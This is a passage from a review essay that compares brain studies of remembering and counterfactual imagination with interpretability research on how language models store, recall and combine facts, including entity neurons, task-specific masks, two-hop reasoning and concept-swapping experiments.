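| Remember | The event as it happened | 4.1 | 3.9 | – |
| Better outcome | The dog that died recovers | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Worse outcome | The chess game you won is lost | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Changed detail | You meet your sister at lunch, not dinner | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
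| Control | Ordering objects by size | 4.8 | – | – |

The researchers used partial least squares, a method for finding whole-brain patterns of activity that vary with the task. They found one significant pattern, which separated remembering, imagining better outcomes and imagining worse outcomes from the control task. The regions in this pattern were mostly in the core network and included the posterior cingulate cortex, the precuneus beside it, and a patch of the right parahippocampal gyrus that extended into the hippocampus.

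The changed-detail condition didn't contribute reliably to the pattern, which is odd because moving a meal from dinner to lunch departs least from memory of the three counterfactual conditions. But although its confidence interval included zero, that doesn't show that it differed from the other two. The method also found no second pattern separating counterfactuals from memories. With 17 people, this is weak evidence that no such difference exists.

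The design also makes it hard to keep recall out of the counterfactual conditions. To imagine the dog recovering, people read about an operation they remembered, and many probably thought of what really happened. Part of the overlap may therefore come from recalling the event during the counterfactual task. Combining details at random reduces this problem, but some of the resulting events could not have happened, as Parikh, Ruzic and colleagues (2018) point out.

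In an experiment that De Brigard and colleagues summarise, Van Hoeck and colleagues asked people to remember past events, imagine future ones, or imagine better outcomes to bad past events. Imagining better outcomes engaged prefrontal, inferior parietal and left temporal cortex more than the other two tasks did. So episodic counterfactual thinking shares much of its network with recall but seems to need additional activity, which could come from anything that makes the task harder or stranger than remembering.

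### Effort, novelty, plausibility and detail

Effort is the easiest of these to check. In De Brigard and colleagues' experiment, the time to the button press did not differ significantly between conditions, partly because the researchers adjusted the control task to slow people down, so the overlap is unlikely to reflect time spent on the task. But the button press marks only when an event came to mind, and people may still have worked harder to elaborate on some events than others.

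Plausibility is difficult to separate from vividness. Using data from 15 of the 17 participants, the researchers divided the imagined better and worse outcomes into those that people rated likely and those they rated unlikely. Likely alternatives produced activity more like remembering than unlikely ones did, even when the researchers left out the control task. But people also rated likely alternatives much more vivid than unlikely ones (4.1 against 2.6), and memories averaged 3.9. Likely alternatives may therefore have resembled memories only because both were vivid.

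A further analysis controlled for vividness and looked for activity that still varied with likelihood. For worse outcomes, activity in the right hippocampus rose with likelihood. For better outcomes, activity rose with likelihood in parts of the left frontal lobe instead. Plausibility therefore still had some effect after controlling for vividness, but the regions differed between better and worse outcomes, and the statistical threshold was lenient (p < 0.005 in clusters of at least ten voxels). Parikh and colleagues simplify these results when they conclude that more plausible events recruit core regions to a greater extent.

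Detail was better matched in the 2007 experiment on past and future events. The two kinds of event did not differ in detail, emotion, personal significance or visual perspective, so none of these is a good explanation for the extra activity when participants constructed future events.

Novelty remains a problem in both experiments. Addis and colleagues suggested that the right hippocampus may have responded to future events because they were new. It may also have been storing them. *Memories of the Future* describes an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which people imagined future events and then took a memory test. Hippocampal activity had been higher for the events they later remembered, even after the researchers controlled for detail. In *The Hippocampus and Imagining the Future*, Addis and Schacter (2012) accept that the activity could reflect combining details, storing the result,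 or both.

Researchers could try to remove novelty by having people imagine the same alternative several times before the scan, but repetition also changes plausibility. De Brigard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found alternatives to their own memories less plausible after imagining them repeatedly. De Brigard, Parikh and colleagues (2017) designed a three-session experiment on repetition because researchers knew almost nothing about how it affects brain activity during counterfactual thinking.

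### Reasoning from a false premise

*Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, a 2015 review, reports that counterfactual thought engages much the same network as autobiographical memory and imagining the future. The evidence it cites includes the experiments by De Brigard and Van Hoeck, in which people imagined alternatives to their own memories. Those experiments can't show that the network is active in the Rome question, when somebody infers Italian from Rome.

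Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, give a reason to treat recalling and imagining alternatives as separate tasks. They tested patients with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, using two counterfactual tasks that did not draw on the patients' own past. Apart from a subtle difference, the patients did about as well as matched controls. They could break an event into parts, add to it, reorder its parts and work out a plausible alternative.

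This appears to conflict with Arruda and Quian Quiroga's report that such patients have difficulty generating fictitious scenarios. The two findings are consistent if the hippocampus matters for building a detailed scene but not for every inference from a false premise. The false premises that researchers give language models usually don't require such a scene, so experiments on imagined personal events are a poor guide to what researchers should find in those models.

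### The process and the concept

Most of these contrasts locate the process of simulating an event, not the concepts used in the simulation. De Brigard and colleagues averaged over trials about dogs, chess games and restaurants before comparing them with the control task, so activity that distinguished the dog from the chess game mostly disappeared.

A hypothetical experiment shows how much this can hide. People remember visiting the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum, then imagine how each visit could have gone differently. Both regions in the table respond at 4 to a control task.

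| | Remember tower | Remember Colosseum | Alternative, tower | Alternative, Colosseum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Region 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Averaged over the landmarks, region 1 responds more strongly than in the control task, by 2 units for remembering and 3 units for imagining alternatives. It therefore appears on both maps as a shared location, but its response is the same for either landmark. Region 2 averages 4 in each task, so it appears on neither map. However, it is the only region that distinguishes the tower from the Colosseum, and it does so equally well in both tasks.

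De Brigard and colleagues cite a study of people with prefrontal damage who had trouble producing counterfactual thoughts about their own lives spontaneously, but not when somebody prompted them. Damage can therefore affect how people produce these thoughts while apparently leaving them with the memories and concepts they need.

A researcher could look for where people use the concept of the tower in counterfactual thought by training a decoder to tell the two landmarks apart during recall, then testing it on the imagined alternatives. None of the experiments above did this. Anderson (2025), in *Neural Decoding of Autobiographical Visual Imagery cued by Text*, notes that researchers have thoroughly mapped activation in the default mode network by contrasting tasks, which leaves open how the network represents what people imagine.

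### Images of imagined scenes

Andrew Anderson and colleagues addressed that question in a 2026 *Science Advances* study. (He is not the Nathan Anderson who worked with Braga on imagined scenes and speech.) According to the Medical College of Wisconsin's *MCW Researcher Harnesses AI to Pinpoint Mental Imagery in the Brain*, 50 people drew on their own experience to imagine 20 scenarios, such as shopping or a wedding, and briefly described each mental image aloud. Later, in an fMRI scanner, they silently imagined the same scenarios again.

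The researchers gave the descriptions to Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. It made five pictures for each scenario from each person, about 5,000 in all. An image-recognition network then converted the pictures into lists of numbers that reflected the people, objects, buildings and landscapes in them.

The researchers then compared the pictures with the brain activity using representational similarity analysis. If a brain network represents what the scenes look like, pairs of scenarios with similar pictures should also produce similar activity there. The 20 scenarios give 190 pairs, such as wedding and party or wedding and driving.

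Scenes that look alike also tend to have similar descriptions, so the match might reflect meaning and not appearance. An earlier conference version, Anderson (2025), in *Modeling the Visualization of Personal Experiences during Imagination in Medial Temporal DMN*, dealt with this by measuring the similarity of the descriptions with a language model, GPT-2, and calculating a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (BV − BL × VL) / √((1 − BL²) × (1 − VL²))

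BV is the correlation between brain and picture similarities, BL between brain and language similarities, and VL between picture and language similarities. If BV and BL are both 0.20 and VL is 0.50, the correlation between brain and picture similarities is about 0.12 after controlling for language similarities, so the pictures still explain some of the brain similarities that the language model does not. If BV is 0.10 and the other two values are unchanged, the controlled correlation is zero.

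Of 17 brain networks, the medial temporal subsystem of the default mode network showed by far the strongest match with the pictures after this correction. The language model accounted for this subsystem's activity about as well as the pictures did, and did better than them in several other networks. *Medial temporal default mode network selectively encodes autobiographical visual imagery* (Anderson, 2026) also reports that the match with the pictures was specific to each participant and did not appear when people read without imagining. This specificity matters because people may picture different scenes for the same kind of event, such as a wedding in a church or on a beach.

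This is better evidence about content than a contrast between imagining and a control task, since every condition involved imagining and only the scenes differed. But the content was a whole scene, and nobody isolated a single concept within it. The conference version also took its visual features from the last layer of the image-recognition network, which mostly reflects what kinds of object are present, so "visual similarity" there is closer to "contains the same sorts of things" than to "looks the same". GPT-2 is also an old and fairly small model, and a better one might account for more of the match.

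People imagined experiences like ones they had had, and they were not asked to change how an event turned out. The study is therefore much more relevant to recall and imagery than to counterfactual use. People also never viewed the scenes, so the study can't show whether the network represents a wedding the same way when someone is watching one.

### Does thought reuse perception?

These findings bear on a dispute in philosophy about what thoughts consist of. Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle, the structure that carries the content. A map and a sentence can both tell you that the Eiffel Tower is near the Seine, but they are different vehicles. Concept empiricists such as Prinz and Barsalou hold that the vehicles of thought are perceptual representations that the brain reactivates, or copies of them. Weiskopf, in *Concept empiricism and the vehicles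 of thought*, separates four versions of the claim:

| | Entirely perceptual | Partly perceptual |
|---|---|---|
| All thoughts | Strong global empiricism | Weak global empiricism |
| Some thoughts | Strong local empiricism | Weak local empiricism |

Weiskopf argues against strong global empiricism, whose defenders identify concepts by their function. A concept helps people categorise things and draw inferences, and people can activate it themselves when the thing is absent. Perceptual representations can do all this, so empiricists conclude that concepts are perceptual representations.

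Weiskopf replies that other parts of the brain pass the same test. One candidate is the convergence zone, a group of neurons that receives signals from sensory areas and can later make those areas repeat a pattern of activity. Convergence zones are active when people categorise things, and other brain areas can activate them without an outside stimulus. They may also record which features belong together, since activity for red, blue, round and square doesn't alone show whether someone is thinking of a red ball and a blue box or a blue ball and a red box.

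Prinz answers that convergence zones only coordinate activity in sensory areas, where the thought itself occurs. Weiskopf objects that this assumes what empiricists need to prove, and that a mechanism that coordinates activity can also represent something. Suppose someone decides whether dogs have spleens by recalling a picture from an anatomy book. Whatever controls the search has to retrieve pictures of dogs and not of frogs, so it probably represents dogs too. Dogs are then represented in two places, and Weiskopf sees no good reason to count only the perceptual representation as the thought.

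Weiskopf cites some evidence for non-perceptual representations from an experiment in which monkeys learned to sort computer-generated images into cats and dogs. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex fired for all the dogs and others for all the cats, and their responses changed when the monkeys learned new categories. This doesn't prove that human thought works in the same way. Weiskopf thinks there is a strong case that convergence zones are non-perceptual representations, but calls it highly conjectural that they also represent the logical structure of a thought. The argument doesn't rule out weaker versions of empiricism, and Weiskopf thinks the evidence best fits the view that thoughts are partly perceptual.

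The neurons that kept their axes when patients closed their eyes are good evidence that imagery reuses perceptual vehicles. But the patients were told to picture something, so the result is weak evidence about thoughts that need no picture. Overlap elsewhere in the brain is harder to interpret. Braga's group found overlap mainly in regions that Northwestern University's *imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) describes as transmodal, or not specific to one sense. Prinz defines a perceptual representation as one that belongs to a dedicated input system, such as vision. On that definition, a transmodal region can be active during both seeing and imagining without being a perceptual vehicle.

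An empiricist could say that such regions hold copies of perceptual representations. For Weiskopf, a copy must come from the original, have the same content and be in a similar format. Anderson's results don't establish that the formats are similar, because two systems can represent the same scenes as alike even if their formats differ.

Counterfactual thought raises a further difficulty for strong global empiricism. Someone might picture the Eiffel Tower beside the Colosseum because they are remembering a film, planning a sculpture or considering a premise they know is false. The picture could be identical in all three cases, so something else has to represent that the tower isn't really there.

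## Reading, recalling and using a fact in language models

Researchers can record every neuron in a language model, whereas electrodes record only some of the neurons in a brain. They can also switch a neuron off and see which answers change. The best evidence is about reading a well-known name and recalling a fact about it. Researchers have also studied two-step questions a fair amount, but the evidence about false premises is limited.

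### A neuron for each name

Yona and colleagues looked for what they call entity cells, single MLP neurons that respond consistently when a prompt names a particular person, place or thing. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. They searched for a cell for each of 200 popular entities:

1. They wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name.
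2. They standardised each activation by subtracting the neuron's average over 399 generic prompts and dividing by its standard deviation over those prompts. The result is a z-score.
3. They gave each neuron a stability score:

 stability = (average z)² / (standard deviation of z)

4. They took the neuron with the highest score as the candidate cell.

A neuron with an average z of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36. One with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 scores only 16, because its response varies more with the wording.

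The score has two weaknesses. It compares a name with generic text rather than with other names, so a neuron that responds to every politician could rank first for Obama. The standard deviation is also unreliable, because the researchers used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with z-scores of 2.00 and 2.02 scores about 400, while one with 9 and 11 scores 100. The search therefore produces candidates, and the evidence that they matter comes from later tests.

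For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, although nothing in the method favours early layers. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

To test whether recall depends on these neurons, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number, which reverses its output. With a multiplier of −3 on the Obama neuron, the score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 showed a similarly selective loss without general disruption to the model. Reversing a neuron's output is a harsher test than removing it, so the model might still have recalled some of these facts if the neurons had only been removed.

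In the opposite experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the activity at that token to the average for all entities, and then activated one entity's cell. For example, with "Who is the spouse of X?", they would activate the Obama cell and check whether the model's top five predictions included the first token of the right answer. They scored this on 109 questions that the model had answered correctly by the same standard when the name was included.

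The right neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers, compared with 1.8% for either the average activity alone or another entity's neuron. This is a large effect for a single neuron, but the figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the best one.

### The name or the thing

An entity cell is more interesting if it responds to Paris the city and not just to the letters "Paris". Yona and colleagues found that "FBI" and the bureau's full name share a top cell, as do the names for Paris in several languages and scripts, and "Barack Obama" and most of its misspellings. This is good evidence that the cells do not depend on one exact sequence of tokens.

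However, their list of neurons also contains some evidence against this. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the end of the name. Some of these neurons may therefore represent a word and whatever the model associates with it.

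The results also vary a lot between models. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept exactly the same top cell. Models from other developers gave much weaker results:

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, entities that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
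| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also damaged recall for the control entity, so even its 37 cells may be less selective than Qwen's.

For Qwen2.5-7B, though, this is fairly direct evidence that reading and recall share neurons. The researchers found each neuron using prompts that only mentioned the entity, and suppressing it then impaired recall of facts about that entity. The model's left-to-right design guarantees some of this overlap, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will depend on one particular neuron at the entity's name.

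### When a model learns a fact for one task but not another

Yona and colleagues asked their questions in only a few formats. Elhelo and colleagues varied the format instead, to see whether a model draws on one stored copy of a fact however it has to use it. They used facts of five kinds, such as a country's capital and the instrument a musician plays. With the Eiffel Tower, the six formats would look like this:

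| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Completion | The Eiffel Tower is in the country of |
| Fill in the blank | The Eiffel Tower is in \_\_\_. |
| Open question | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? |
| Multiple choice | The same question, with four countries to choose from |
| Negative multiple choice | Which country is the Eiffel Tower *not* in? (two choices) |
| Verification | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in France. |

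The first three are generation tasks, because the model has to produce the answer. The others are discrimination tasks, in which the model only has to recognise the answer.

Their first experiment used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies of the model from many stages of its training. If every task draws on the same copy of a fact, a fact that the model knows in one format should be available in any other format that it can handle. They call this co-emergence:

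step at which the fact appears in a task ≤ the later of (its first appearance in any other task, the step at which the model becomes competent at the task)

For example, the model became competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. If it first gave the tower's country correctly in the fill-in-the-blank format at step 120,000, it should also pick France in the multiple-choice format by then.

In the smaller model, the fact arrived later than this or never arrived in 47.9% of 1,031 pairs of a fact and a task. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%. Changing the threshold for counting a fact as known made little difference in the smaller model, but the strictest threshold reduced the larger model's figure to 33.5%.

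These delays are weaker evidence against a shared copy than they seem. The researchers counted a model as competent at a task once it could retrieve 25% of the facts, so it might still have failed on the other 75%. A single stored copy of each fact could produce the same delays if the model learned to use the easy facts first.

They also ran an interaction test like the one Friston and colleagues proposed for brain scans. If retrieval doesn't depend on the task, the log-probability of a correct answer should be the sum of one term for the fact and one for the task. In the final model, the interaction between fact and task accounted for 23% of the variance. The fact itself accounted for 35%, the task for 3%, and differences between wordings of the same prompt for the remaining 39%.

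An interaction can also arise when the model has only one copy of each fact. Suppose the copy has a strength of 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 2 for an obscure landmark. If open questions use the full strength and verification uses half, the scores are 4 and 2 for open questions and 2 and 1 for verification. The difference between the landmarks is 2 in one task and 1 in the other, which is an interaction. The researchers had to look inside the model to find out whether it uses different parameters for the two tasks.

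### Searching for the parts behind one fact in one task

For each fact and task, Elhelo and colleagues searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons, which they call a mask. They dropped the completion format here and added two-step questions. They used four models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and kept only facts that a model could retrieve reliably in every task.

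An optimiser adjusted each mask for 2,500 steps to reduce a total penalty:

penalty = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × sparsity

- Necessity: removing the selected components should reduce the probability of the correct answer to chance, which is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for one with four choices.
- Sufficiency: the researchers replace the tower's name with placeholder letters, then copy in the selected components' activations from the intact prompt (a form of activation patching). The correct answer should become as likely as it was with the name.
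- Specificity: neither change should affect the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task.
- Sparsity: the mask should contain as few components as possible.

These masks are learned by an optimiser that searches for a whole set of components with particular effects, whereas a simple contrast scores each unit separately. With tens or hundreds of thousands of components to choose from, the search might succeed just by fitting the wording of the prompts, so the researchers tested each mask on wordings they had left out of the search.

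For countries and their official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a mask reduced accuracy on its own fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by no more than 8%. Copying the selected activations into a prompt that lacked the country's name recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. Results were similar for other models and kinds of fact.

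If the masks for France and French behave like the average, removing the components behind the model's answer to the open question would often make it fail that question, but it would still identify French in a multiple-choice list. This is strong evidence that some components matter much more for a fact in one task than for the same fact in other tasks.

### What the specificity term leaves out

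Elhelo and colleagues go further and conclude that models keep task-specific encodings of facts instead of drawing on a shared store. The masks don't establish this, because the specificity term penalises any component that several tasks share.

Suppose a model answers both an open question and a fill-in-the-blank question about the tower with a probability of 0.9. Component S contributes to both answers, and component A contributes only to the open-question answer. The table gives the penalties for a mask aimed at the open question, except those for sufficiency and sparsity.

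| Components removed | Open question | Fill in the blank | Necessity | Specificity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| S and A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The optimiser will select A alone, although removing S impairs the answer to the open question more. It would select A even if S stored the fact and A only passed it on. Finding such a mask therefore shows that A exists but doesn't rule out S.

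Elhelo and colleagues consider one version of a shared store, in which each task has its own machinery for reading facts from it. They argue that removing a task's machinery should then damage every fact in that task, and removing a stored fact should damage it in every task, but neither happened. They add that any machinery specific to both a fact and a task already encodes which fact it serves, so it makes no difference whether one calls it storage.

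This argument rules out masks that consist entirely of general machinery or entirely of a shared store, but not a shared component outside the masks. In the example above, removing A damages one fact in one task, as they found, while the model still relies on S in both tasks.

The sufficiency results can't settle the matter either. The researchers copied activations from a run in which the model had read the tower's name and everything else was working. If S had already retrieved "France" in that run, A's activation could carry it into the new prompt. The selected activations may therefore be enough to restore an answer even if the selected parameters don't store the fact.

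The researchers also let the masks overlap, to check that they hadn't caused the separation by excluding components used in earlier masks. The average Jaccard overlap between the neurons for one fact in two tasks was still only 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. They think this suggests a very small shared core. But they kept the specificity term, so the components that two tasks actually use could overlap much more.

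A fairer test would reverse the specificity term. The optimiser would look for components whose removal damages the model's answers about the tower's country in every format but doesn't affect its answers about other landmarks. If it found a small set whose removal had the same effect with new wordings, the model would have a shared part for that fact as well as task-specific parts.

### Recognition and written reasoning

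Some tasks were harder to separate than others. Elhelo and colleagues gave each mask an entanglement score from 0 to 1:

entanglement = [(1 − drop on the target) + change in other facts + change in other tasks] / 3

The average score was 0.21 for discrimination tasks and 0.11 for generation tasks. But a mask can get a high score without affecting anything other than the target. If removing it reduces the target by 40% and changes nothing else, its score is (0.6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.2. The higher scores for discrimination could therefore come from weak effects on the target as well as from damage to other tasks.

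A weak effect may indicate shared components, because the specificity term stops the optimiser from removing anything that another task depends on. But the effect may also be weak because discrimination tasks are easier to do with partial knowledge. A model that has stored only the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Europe can pick France from a list that also contains Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya.

The training data fit this second explanation. Facts that a model learned in a generation task appeared on time in other tasks, excluding verification, in 40% to 90% of cases. For facts learned in a discrimination task, the range was 3% to 42%. Models could often recognise an answer without being able to produce it.

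The researchers then let the models write out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). In Gemma-2-9B, with landmarks and their countries, removing a task's own mask reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging mask from another task instead reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first, by 11% to 31%, compared with at most 8% for direct answers.

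Elhelo and colleagues conclude that written reasoning draws on components for other tasks. This is plausible, because a model given a multiple-choice question can write "The Eiffel Tower is in France" before answering, and writing that sentence is a generation task. The results show that a location found with direct answers may be a poor guide to what the model uses when it can reason in writing first, though they don't show that the model combines several stored copies within a single step.

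It isn't clear why the components differ between tasks. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that the format in which a fact appears during training may matter, and compare this with findings that people remember something better when a test matches how they learned it.

### Why the second step may need its own copy

Answering "What is the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower?" takes two steps, from the tower to France and from France to Paris. The model's layers run in a fixed order. If "France" first appears in the residual stream at layer 20, an MLP in layer 10 that turns "France" into "Paris" can't act on it, because that layer has already run. The link from France to Paris must be stored in a later layer, unless the model writes "France" as a word and reads it back as input.

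*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found this problem in a small model, which failed on two-step questions whose second fact it had seen only on its own. In one-step questions, the model's lower layers retrieved the answer and its upper layers only turned it into an output word. In two-step questions, layers 6 to 8 had to retrieve the second fact, which training on single facts had not prepared them to do. The researchers tested this explanation by blocking attention in three layers at a time. The upper layers did not need to attend to the entity in one-step questions, and blocking the lower layers had almost no effect on two-step answers.

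*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by leaving particular facts out of two-step training questions. Without written reasoning, models could use a fact in the first or second step only if they had seen it in that same step during training.

Larger models may avoid the problem by storing facts more than once. According to Elhelo and colleagues, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) showed in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that models store facts from fine-tuning (further training on new material) in more than one layer. The copies support different kinds of multi-step question.

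Elhelo and colleagues' own masks suggest that something similar holds for facts learned in ordinary training. They found separate components for the same fact in a direct question and in a two-step question. Masks for the second step had the lowest entanglement of any task, at 0.08. To make each mask target the right step, the researchers penalised damage to a control question that shared the other step. For "landmark → country → capital", the control was "landmark → country → language". But these masks used the same specificity term as the others, so they too leave open whether both kinds of question also share components.

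A model's failure on a two-step question doesn't prove that it has stored a fact in the wrong place. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on new facts. When related facts were in separate documents, the model completely failed to combine them without writing out its reasoning. It sometimes succeeded when both facts were in the same document or in the prompt, where its attention heads could attend to both at once.

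Language models can fail to use facts even when those facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a question that included three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. No model reliably beat random guessing among the three years. The question required no stored facts, so the difficulty lay in connecting the steps.

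Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, found another possible reason why models fail at two-step questions. They used questions for which a model could answer each step separately, such as who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. For each single-step question, they took the model's activity at the last token and removed what similar prompts had in common. They then measured the angle between the two resulting directions. Models did worse on the combined question when this angle was smaller.

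In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between this closeness and accuracy was −0.855 across groups of questions, and two other models gave similar results. The correlation for individual questions would probably be lower, because grouping averages out much of the variation. Lu and colleagues think similar directions interfere with each other when both are active, so two facts can be stored correctly and still be hard to use together.

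Unlike these studies, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) located use by simply contrasting reasoning with recall. It compared 200 maths problems with 200 trivia questions in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, but a program using only word frequencies reached 96%, so the direction may mostly reflect the vocabulary of maths problems. After reinforcement learning on maths, the best separating direction had moved by about 63 degrees. Like many brain experiments on imagination, the contrast also averages over topics, so it locates a process rather than a concept.

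### The same directions in report and reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether one set of directions serves several tasks in Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary at each layer. This direction tends to make the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, so the direction does not depend on one context.

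They can then swap two concepts. Suppose the "spider" and "ant" directions are at right angles, and the activity has a strength of 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant". After the swap, the strength is 1 along "spider" and 5 along "ant", and the rest of the activity is unchanged.

To test report, they asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changed the answer to "rugby". To test reasoning, they used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears nowhere in the prompt or the answer, but swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

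The spider direction might have worked only because it contained some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests the model represented the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

The best evidence that report and reasoning share these directions comes from an experiment with eight passages. One passage was in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model read a question about it. The model then answered that the language was French, and it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

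"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, but swapping it changed only some of the answers. A researcher comparing activity across the tasks would have found the same direction in each and could have wrongly concluded that the model always used it the same way.

So, with some qualifications, report and reasoning share a representation if "the same place" means the same direction. The study doesn't show that the two tasks use the same neurons or parameters to produce or read that direction. The lens starts from words that the model might say, so a link with report is partly built in. The link with reasoning is more surprising because the method doesn't build it in. The basic method covers only concepts with a single-token name, which excludes the Eiffel Tower.

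These directions also make up only a small part of a concept's representation. Gurnee and colleagues obtained a separate vector for each concept from the activity that concept produced, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could describe and a remainder. In the report task, the lens part contained 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. In two-step questions, the lens part contained 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the top answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. A map that ranks directions by how much activity they account for could easily miss the part that most affects the answers in these tasks.

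Recalling a single fact is harder to classify. The researchers swapped "France" for another country in prompts about its capital, language and continent, and made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. The expected answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. But they also list one-step factual recall among the tasks the model can do without these directions. Both results can be true, because putting "China" into the model's activity may cause it to retrieve the wrong capital, while removing "France" from these directions may leave enough information elsewhere for it to retrieve Paris.

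### When a premise contradicts a stored fact

Suppose a prompt says "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Attention heads at the last token can copy "Rome" from the premise, while the model's ordinary recall still raises the logit for "Paris". Both contributions go into the same residual stream. If copying adds 7 to the logit for "Rome" and recall adds 5 to the logit for "Paris", the model will give "Rome" about 7 times the probability of "Paris" (e² ≈ 7.4), even though it has also retrieved the true fact.

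In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced this kind of competition in two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Given a prompt such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model could copy "Google" or recall "Apple". Attention heads contributed most of the difference between the two words' scores at the last token. The most important heads attended mainly to "Google", and some raised its score while others lowered it. Heads that lowered the score of "Google" helped "Apple" more than any that raised the score of "Apple".

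A contrast between prompts with false and true premises might therefore find heads that promote or suppress copying, whatever the prompt is about. These heads would be involved in handling a false premise, but they would not be where the model represents the iPhone or the Eiffel Tower.

Copying is also much simpler than answering the Rome question, where the model has to take "Rome" from the premise and then recall a true fact about Rome, the language of its signs. It may do this with the same components it uses for an ordinary two-step question. If so, counterfactual use would differ from ordinary recall only in choosing the premise over the stored location.

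The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues make this more plausible. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the rest of the model continued as if the animal were an ant and retrieved the right number of legs for an ant. But the researchers had not given the model a false premise. The swap also weakened "spider" while strengthening "ant", whereas a model given a false premise can still retrieve the true fact as well.

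A direct test could compare "Suppose the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. What language are the signs around it in?" with the same question about the Colosseum, which really is in Rome. Researchers would find the components that retrieve Italian in the Colosseum question and remove them. If the model then also failed the Eiffel Tower question, but could still name the city in the premise, both questions would share their last step, from Rome to Italian.

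### Could early access be shared and later retrieval separate?

Yona and colleagues found single neurons that affect recall of facts about an entity, while Elhelo and colleagues found that models use separate components for the same fact in different tasks. Both findings could be right if a model recognises the Eiffel Tower with the same early neurons in every task, then retrieves its country with different components depending on the task.

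This is only a hypothesis. The strongest evidence for entity cells comes from Qwen2.5-7B, but Elhelo and colleagues used OLMo-2 and Gemma-2. Neither group tested the other's components. The masks wouldn't reveal a shared entity cell anyway, because suppressing it would damage the fact in every task, so the specificity term would exclude it.

The shared directions that Gurnee and colleagues found could come between the two stages. Yona and colleagues' cells are nearly all in the first fifth of Qwen2.5-7B, and the lens gives little readable information in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. This order is plausible, but it combines results from different models, and none of these studies traced a single fact through all three stages.

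One experiment could test the main prediction. Researchers would find an entity cell and a set of task masks for the same landmark in the same model, remove each in turn, and ask the same questions every time. If early access is shared and later retrieval is separate, the results should look like this:

| Removed | Open question | Multiple choice | Two-step question | Questions about the Colosseum |
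|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower's entity cell | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unaffected |
| The mask for the open question | Fails | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The mask for the two-step question | Unaffected | Unaffected | Fails | Unaffected |

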